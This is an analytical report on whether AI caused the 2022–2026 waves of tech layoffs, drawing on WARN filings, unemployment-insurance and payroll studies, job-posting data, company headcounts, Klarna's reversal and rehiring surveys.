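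Overhiring and AI can also contribute to the same layoff. A company may keep more people than it needs for years because layoffs are unpleasant, and cut them only when it has a plan based on AI or can use AI as an excuse. If it had a plan, AI determined when those people lost their jobs, even if the company would have cut them eventually. If AI was only an excuse, the cut is AI washing. The two cases would look the same in a press release, and probably to many of the employees.

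Counts of AI-attributed cuts can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Lichtenberg notes that they leave out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises and teams that shrink through attrition. AI could therefore be reducing employment at companies that have never mentioned it in a layoff announcement.

The available surveys of executives ask mostly about plans. CFO Brew mentions a study in which finance chiefs expected their workforces to move away from routine clerical work and towards skilled technical jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work it could automate, and they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match.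 They expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. If most employers think this way, few would cut staff on expectations alone. But Block's management reasoned differently, and a few companies of that size can account for a large part of a layoff wave.

### What employers tick in New York

New York's labour department added a question about automation to its WARN form in March 2025. Employers filing a notice must now tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. They cited economic circumstances, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or relocation.

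If 5% of the companies had cut jobs because of AI (roughly AI's share of announced job cuts nationally in 2025) and all had reported it, the chance that none of 160 would tick the box would be less than one in 3,000. But AI-attributed cuts are concentrated in a few large companies, so the share of notices involving AI could be much lower than the share of jobs. If only 1% of notices involved AI, the chance of no ticks would be about one in five.

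The form may also miss some AI-related layoffs. The legislature did not amend the state's WARN law when the department added the box, so employers may think an answer is optional. The form doesn't clearly define automation or explain whether AI has to be the only reason. A company that moved money from salaries to data centres could truthfully leave the box empty. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

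Employers also have less reason to credit AI on the form than in a memo. Crediting AI in a memo may impress investors, while ticking the box creates an official record that unions and politicians can use. The empty boxes are good evidence that employers don't want to report automation to the state, but weaker evidence that none of them automated anything.

New state laws may produce better records. Connecticut has required employers to report links between layoffs and AI since October 2026. California's law takes effect in July 2027 and provides for a quarterly public summary, although Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that it leaves penalties and size thresholds unchanged. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would go further by requiring companies with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people AI had displaced and how many jobs they had left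 unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The governor had not signed it by late August.

### Unemployment rose before ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs that AI could affect with jobs it couldn't. Frank and colleagues did this with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits in each state. They also measured each group's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that language models could affect, which ranges from 7% in construction to 74% in computing and mathematics.

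People in occupations exposed to AI usually have a 20% to 80% lower risk of unemployment. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The change began months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The risk in the most exposed occupations then levelled off, when it should have kept rising if AI were the cause.

Interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. When Frank and colleagues left rates out, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed for exposed occupations responding more strongly than others to the Federal Reserve's main rate, adding the ChatGPT period explained less than an additional 0.1% of the variation, and its effect was no longer statistically significant.

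Frank and colleagues' work comes closest of all this research to measuring layoffs, because it uses data on unemployment insurance, which people generally claim after losing a job. It is strong evidence against AI as a cause of the first wave, but weaker evidence about the second, since the data end before Amazon's January 2026 round and the layoffs at Block, Oracle and Meta. The data also miss people who found another job without claiming benefits.

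Frank and colleagues found that in a few states, including California and Washington, the unemployment risk for computing and mathematical workers did increase after ChatGPT's release. Meta, Google, Salesforce, Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in those two states. A correction of pandemic hiring would have raised the risk in the same places, so the increase doesn't prove that AI was responsible. But the national result can't rule out that AI played a role at these companies.

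### Young workers and slower hiring

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment is for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of US workers up to June 2026, to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. The gap had widened steadily since August 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

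The 19% is relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs. If that employment had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean an 11% fall in exposed jobs. If it had grown by 25%, employment in exposed jobs would have risen slightly.

A gap like this can open without any layoffs, because workers leave the age group when they turn 26. A company that stopped hiring graduates would lose about a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds within a year, even if it dismissed nobody. The managers and senior engineers who lost their jobs at Amazon and Microsoft mostly belong to older groups, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference between AI-exposed and other occupations.

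Frank and colleagues dispute that ChatGPT was the turning point for young people. They followed the careers of 10.6 million people on LinkedIn and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were entering exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes. The shortfall began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so some of the 19% may be due to higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. But the rate rises of 2022 are a poor explanation for why the gap was still widening in 2026, and AI is a more natural one.

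Research from other countries also suggests that AI, where it has any effect, is changing hiring more than layoffs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which companies highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior jobs. In Denmark, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the effects on workers at less than 1%.

### Fewer AI-exposed jobs on offer

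Companies can also respond to AI by advertising different jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to identify the tasks in each posting and classify them by whether AI could greatly reduce the time they took. By this measure, the average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

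Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of the decline came from advertising different jobs and how much from changing what the jobs involved. If *w* is a type of job's share of postings and *e* is its exposure, average exposure is the sum of *we* over all types. A change in that average, Δ*E*, divides into three parts:

Δ*E* = Σ *e*Δ*w* + Σ *w*Δ*e* + Σ Δ*w*Δ*e*.

Suppose half of all postings are for programmers, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 20%. The average is 40%. If programmers' share of postings falls to 40%, the average drops to 36%, and that 4-point drop is the part due to hiring. If their share stays the same but employers rewrite programming jobs so that exposure falls to 50%, the average drops to 35%, and that 5-point drop is the part due to redesign. The last term covers the overlap when both happen.

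From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs companies advertised accounted for 52% of the decline, redesign of the jobs themselves for 39.5%, and the overlap between the two for 8.5%. For senior jobs, changes in which jobs companies advertised accounted for 71%. The content of the work changed more in junior jobs.

The calculation splits the change into parts but doesn't identify its cause. If higher interest rates made software companies stop recruiting, programmers' share of postings would fall, which would look like a move away from AI-exposed work. Interest rates don't explain redesign as easily, because redesign changes the tasks within the same kind of job. Neither part measures layoffs, since a company can dismiss people without changing its job postings, and vice versa.

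### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is 8% more than Challenger's total since 2023, excluding November, and Goldman's and Challenger's October figures are almost identical. Goldman Sachs seems to be counting largely the same announcements, so its count isn't a separate check on whether employers' explanations are true.

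The other figure comes from a Goldman Sachs model, which estimated as of June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it added. That number includes people companies never hired, so the number of layoffs behind it could be much smaller. Even if they were all layoffs, they would make up only 0.6% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in an average month. The losses would still matter to people in the few occupations where Goldman Sachs sees them: marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs.

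Dong and Briggs also found that, outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. The relationship is statistically significant, but tech companies both adopted AI early and overhired during the pandemic, so an industry comparison can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of overhiring.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compared industries' payrolls up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment. Job losses at existing workplaces were 1.1 percentage points higher in the more exposed industries, but with a standard error of 1.9, the true difference could plausibly be zero or almost 5 points. According to the paper, payroll totals can't yet distinguish a slow spread of AI from no effect at all. If AI is having an effect, it should appear first within occupations and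 in the hiring of beginners, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it.

### What AI could do when companies made the cuts

AI could not have done the work of the people laid off at the start of the first wave. Meta announced its 11,000 layoffs three weeks before ChatGPT was released. GitHub Copilot had been publicly available since June 2022, but it was a coding tool and could not do a recruiter's work. However, companies could already have been moving money towards AI, and some executives said they were.

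One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that AI can complete half the time. According to Frank and colleagues, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three months since 2024. At the faster rate, it would have grown about 40-fold between Meta's cut of 3,600 jobs in January 2025 and its much larger cut in May 2026. Coding agents that could take on a whole task became widely useful only during that period. It is therefore hard to believe that AI replaced many of the engineers Microsoft laid off in May 2025, but much more plausible that it replaced workers in some of the cuts a year later.

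A tool that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work, and companies take time to reorganise around it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption by having a language model score companies' annual reports. In 2025, 62% of the tech companies in the S&P 500 share index either used AI in production, with financial results in mind, or had built it deeply into the business. Across all companies in the index, the figure was 21%, up from 5% in 2022.

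High scores don't necessarily mean AI had replaced employees. Meta got the top score partly because AI is central to its products. Yu and colleagues also found no significant association between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee. If AI had already allowed many companies to do the same work with fewer people, their revenue per employee should have risen. That result covers the years up to 2025, so it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

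The case that AI directly replaced workers is strongest for the cuts made from spring 2026 onwards. Yet tech companies announced far fewer cuts in November than in a typical month earlier in the year, when AI tools were worse. Companies that no longer fill vacancies when people leave could still be replacing workers with AI, but layoff counts wouldn't include this.

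## What happened afterwards to the workers and the jobs?

Most tech workers who found new jobs after a layoff in 2022 did so within three months, and pay held up well. People laid off in 2025 and 2026 are taking longer to find work and accepting pay cuts more often. The largest companies had rebuilt most of their headcount by 2025, but there were still only about half as many openings for software engineers as before the pandemic.

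### Finding work after the first wave

The job site ZipRecruiter surveyed 2,550 US residents who had started a new job between April and October 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that about 79% of those laid off in tech had found the job within three months of starting to look. The share for laid-off workers in all industries was 83%, according to Fox Business' *Laid off Tech workers quickly find new jobs*. Recruiting News Network reported that 5% of the tech workers had searched for more than six months, down from 26% of those hired between August 2021 and February 2022. The share who found work within a month also fell, to 37% from 50% in a survey that February, according to Mezha.Media.

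These figures make the job market look better than it was, because ZipRecruiter surveyed only people who had found a job. The hiring period it covered also ended just before Meta, Amazon and Google began laying off tens of thousands of people.

ZipRecruiter conducted a second survey, the *Survey of Recently Laid-Off Workers* (2023), after those layoffs had begun. In January 2023, it questioned more than 2,000 people who had lost a job in any industry in the previous six months. Fortune (2023) reported that more than half found a new job within a month and over 80% within three months. Only 4% said the search took more than six months, but that figure means little because hardly anyone in the sample had been out of work that long.

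In the 2022 survey, 74% of the rehired tech workers had stayed in the industry. Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) found that before mid-2022 about half of tech employees who changed jobs stayed in tech, but by mid-2023 more than 60% were leaving. The two findings cover different months, and Revelio's also includes people who resigned. Education gained the most, and aerospace and defence, energy and finance also took a larger share than before. Entry-level employees were the most likely to leave tech.

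Workers who stayed in tech earned 18.6% more on average in their new jobs, and those who left the industry earned 12% more. Those who stayed tended to join less prestigious companies than people who had switched jobs during the boom. Revelio suggests that smaller tech firms used higher pay to attract people they could not have hired earlier. The averages probably overstate the gains of laid-off workers because they include people who resigned, usually for a better offer.

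### A slower market for the second wave

US employers had nearly 11 million job openings in early 2023. In 2025 they averaged 7.1 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Unemployment was still low, at 4.3% in January 2026 and 4.1% in August, compared with about 3.5% in early 2023. But the bureau's *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026) reports an average gain of only 31,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before August, and the information sector lost jobs in August even as total employment rose.

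In a market like that, workers tend to keep their jobs, but those who lose one have trouble finding another. Horsley (2026), in *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one*, reports that nearly four in ten people use up their unemployment benefits before finding a new job. In most states those benefits last up to 26 weeks.

The closest national measure for tech is the number of information-sector workers who have been unemployed for at least 15 weeks. Monthly figures in YCharts' *US Unemployed Persons* average about 27,000 from March 2022 to July 2023. The number was 72,000 in spring 2025 and 60,000 a year later, both more than twice the earlier average. The figures fluctuate from month to month and include film and publishing, but the difference is too large to be noise. The increase had already appeared by spring 2025, before Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs and before most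 employers had begun to cite AI as a reason for cuts, so the layoffs of 2026 can't have caused it.

Online postings for computer and mathematical jobs in the Seattle area fell 44% between September 2022 and September 2026 (Clarridge, 2026, *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges*). Over the same period, the number of potential job seekers from those occupations in the state's unemployment insurance system rose from 900 to 3,747, so postings per job seeker fell by about 87%. The job market was unusually good in September 2022, since Amazon and Microsoft had not yet made their first large cuts.

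Clarridge describes one worker, Christina Diaz, who had lost two tech jobs and applied for about 300 more. She collected tickets at a stadium before she found contract work. Tech layoffs can also hurt the local economy, because people who lose high salaries spend less locally. The average salary in Washington's information sector was $290,455 in 2025, three times the state average. A study for the state's technology trade association estimates that each tech job supports three others, though the association has an interest in a high estimate.

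Re-employment did not worsen between the two periods, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. *Worker Displacement* (2024) reports that 65.7% of those who lost such a job between 2021 and 2023 were working in January 2024. The bureau's later survey found that 66.1% of those who lost one between 2023 and 2025 were working in January 2026, although the number of people who lost such jobs had risen from 2.6 million to 3.3 million.

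These survey results are a useful check on the gloomier reports, but they provide little information about the second wave of tech layoffs. They cover every industry, both periods include 2023, and the later survey took place before the layoffs at Block, Oracle and Meta. The three-year rule also excludes many people whom tech companies hired during the boom and laid off soon afterwards.

### Lower pay and new occupations

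At the end of 2025, 40% of white-collar workers who changed jobs took a pay cut of more than 10%, the highest share in at least a decade. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) cites this figure from Revelio Labs. It can't be compared directly with the average raises Revelio reported for the first wave, because average pay can rise even when many people take cuts. Still, the high share of large pay cuts suggests that job seekers had less bargaining power. The weaker market also affected some first-wave workers, including a senior manager described in the article who lost his job in 2023 and eventually took a six-month contract as a technician.

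Job seekers also seem to have become less choosy. Fortune (2026) reported that 25.2% of new hires told ZipRecruiter in the last quarter of 2025 that they had landed their dream job, down from 36.2% a quarter earlier.

Pay in the industry has meanwhile risen quickly. Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings in the information sector rose 5.2% in the year to August 2026, compared with 3.1% across the economy. Some of this increase may come from companies laying off lower-paid staff, which raises the average wage without anybody getting a raise.

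Goldman Sachs economists studied 40 years of data on job losses caused by technology. Workers from disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find a new job than other laid-off workers, and their real earnings fell by at least three percentage points more, Fortune (2026) reported. Many moved into more routine work because the technology had made their skills less valuable. If AI has the same effect, the 2025–2026 layoffs should do workers more lasting harm than those of 2022–2023. But this applies only to people whose occupations AI has disrupted, and many of those laid off in 2025 and 2026 lost their jobs for other reasons.

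More people are also changing the kind of work they do. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) found that 38.5% of job switchers moved into a different job category, up from 35% in 2019. AI and data-centre technician jobs were among those attracting newcomers fastest. Some tech workers continue to move into other industries, as they did in 2023. BriefGlance's *Beyond the Layoffs* (2026) reports that tech hiring grew 8% in health care and 4% in manufacturing. It also reports that job openings rose 9% from a year earlier, but hiring rose only 1%.

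### The large companies grew back

The table uses the companies' annual and quarterly reports to follow their worldwide headcount, in thousands.

| Company | Before most first-wave cuts | After them | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 87.3 (Sept 2022) | 67.3 (Dec 2023) | 78.9 (Dec) |
| Alphabet | 190.2 (Dec 2022) | 182.5 (Dec 2023) | 190.2 (Sept) |
| Amazon | 1,541 (Dec 2022) | 1,525 (Dec 2023) | 1,578 (Sept) |
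| Microsoft | 221 (June 2022) | 221 (June 2023) | 228 (June) |
| Salesforce | 79.4 (Jan 2023) | 72.7 (Jan 2024) | 76.5 (Jan) |

Alphabet was back to its old size, and Amazon and Microsoft were larger than before. Amazon's total mostly reflects its warehouse staff, so it can't be used to tell whether the corporate jobs returned. Microsoft's headcount did not fall in the year it laid off 10,000 people, because it hired about as many people as it lost. Meta had regained 58% of the jobs it shed after its pandemic peak.

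These totals support the claim that jobs came back after the first wave, but the new jobs may not be the same kinds of jobs, and some may be in other countries. Information-sector employment in Washington state was 8.3% lower in September 2026 than in December 2022, although both Microsoft and Amazon had grown worldwide by 2025.

At Meta, the 2026 layoffs have undone the recovery in headcount. The company reported 75,472 employees at the end of June 2026, but that figure included about 8,000 people who had lost their jobs in May. Without them, the total is roughly 67,500, almost exactly the same as at the end of 2023. Oracle is still shrinking. In October it began another round that may affect as many as 3,000 people in India alone, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026).

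### Klarna and the meaning of a reversal

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the usual example of an employer that replaced people with AI and regretted it. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's chats. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human.

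The recruitment began with two freelance agents, Fortune (2025) reported, and Klarna was testing an "Uber type of setup" in which people in Sweden would choose their own hours for pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41) an hour. Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He still expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year, mostly through departures, heise online's *After AI offensive* noted.

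Klarna changed its mind about customer service but did not restore the old jobs. The new jobs it planned involved different work on different terms, and were partly for different people. The AI assistant kept most of its share of the work. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

### How many people are rehired?

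Few laid-off workers return to their old employer. Visier, which sells workforce software, analysed records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of those laid off later came back, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate, which covers layoffs of every kind, has been rising.

Employers report far more rehiring in surveys. Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals in February 2026 whose organisations had made layoffs in the past year. Among those with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for a quarter to a half of the roles and 35.6% for more than half, according to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. If these organisations had all cut the same number of jobs, they would have rehired for at least 26% of the roles, five times Visier's rate. However,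 Orgvue, another workforce software company, found that only 32% of organisations with AI-linked layoffs had brought any staff back, according to Fair Play Talks.

Visier's results differ from the surveys' partly because companies can refill a role with someone new, and Visier's payroll records can't show how often they did. But Careerminds and Orgvue asked about much the same thing, and their results still differ by a factor of two. Visier's records are more trustworthy than either survey because they don't depend on what a manager remembers or counts as rehiring.

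The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying people off for AI. According to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of such layoffs, with the jobs returning abroad or at much lower pay. Suppose a company lays off 100 support staff who each earn $50,000 and later hires 50 people in another country at $15,000 each. The company has restored half the jobs for 15% of the old wage bill, and none of the original workers benefits.

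Oracle's cuts in India are a reason to doubt that work always moves to cheaper countries. Adidas also expects to lose 300 to 350 of the roughly 700 people at its technology centre near Delhi, including software engineers and data scientists. Moving a job abroad saves less if AI can do part of it, so some companies may automate work they would once have sent overseas.

Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. It adds that the economy, not just automation, influenced most recent cuts. A company that cut staff because demand was weak may rehire when demand recovers, and that would not show whether AI can do the job.

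An employer may regret losing experienced people, or handling the layoffs badly, and still need fewer staff. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a separate Gartner survey of 350 executives that compared job cuts with financial returns. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but they were no more likely than the others to report higher returns.

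### Who is hiring now

In May 2026 tech companies announced about 38,000 job cuts in the US, their highest monthly total in two years. They also led all industries in announced hiring plans that month, according to Challenger figures reported in *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026). Across all industries, hiring plans were up 36% for the year by November, Blumenfeld reports, though hiring plans, like announced cuts, are only intentions.

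Job postings show which skills companies want. The job site Indeed compares the current number of postings with the number in February 2020, which it sets at 100. The recruiting-software company Pin gives Indeed's figures for July 2025.

| Type of job | Postings (February 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | 159 |
| All tech jobs | 64 |
| Software engineers | 51 |

Postings for Android, iOS, Java and web developers had each fallen by more than 60%. The index for all occupations was 101 in late June 2026, according to Recruiting News Network, so the shortage of openings was largely confined to tech. Pin reports that tech postings have been rising in 2026, with demand heavily favouring AI. Developer postings had reached their lows before Amazon's October 2025 layoffs, so the software job market had not recovered from the first wave by then, even though the largest employers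 had.

Consulting firms want "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside a client's business to make AI systems useful. Free Press Journal reports that openings for them at five large firms reached 1,404 in the year to May 2026, while total postings at seven firms fell by about 24%. Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027, but employers nominate the trainees, so people who have just lost their jobs can't easily get in.

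Entry-level applicants have gained the least since the layoffs. TechSpot notes that companies reversing AI-related cuts may rehire experienced employees and leave beginners no better off. Goldman Sachs found a slight link across industries between AI adoption and unemployment among workers under 30, though Fortune (2026) cautioned that this was not yet a clear break with the past. The link is consistent with payroll data showing weaker employment among young people in AI-exposed jobs. In 2022–2023, junior staff could move to other industries that were eager for tech skills, but those industries are now hiring less freely.

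### Are the 2026 jobs gone for good?

Meta grew again in 2024 and 2025 after its first wave of layoffs. But in June 2023, seven months after the first large cuts, it was still shrinking, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the jobs were gone. December 2026 is only seven months after the May layoffs, so a conclusion drawn at that point could also be wrong. On the same timetable, Meta would not start growing again until the middle of 2027.

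Some laid-off workers have barely begun to appear in the data, such as the former Cloudflare employees who will receive full base pay until the end of December.

Even a full recovery in headcount would not show that the same jobs had returned. Meta could have 79,000 employees again in 2028, but with AI engineers in place of programme managers. Customer support may provide an earlier test, because companies say AI already does the work there and Gartner forecasts rehiring by 2027.
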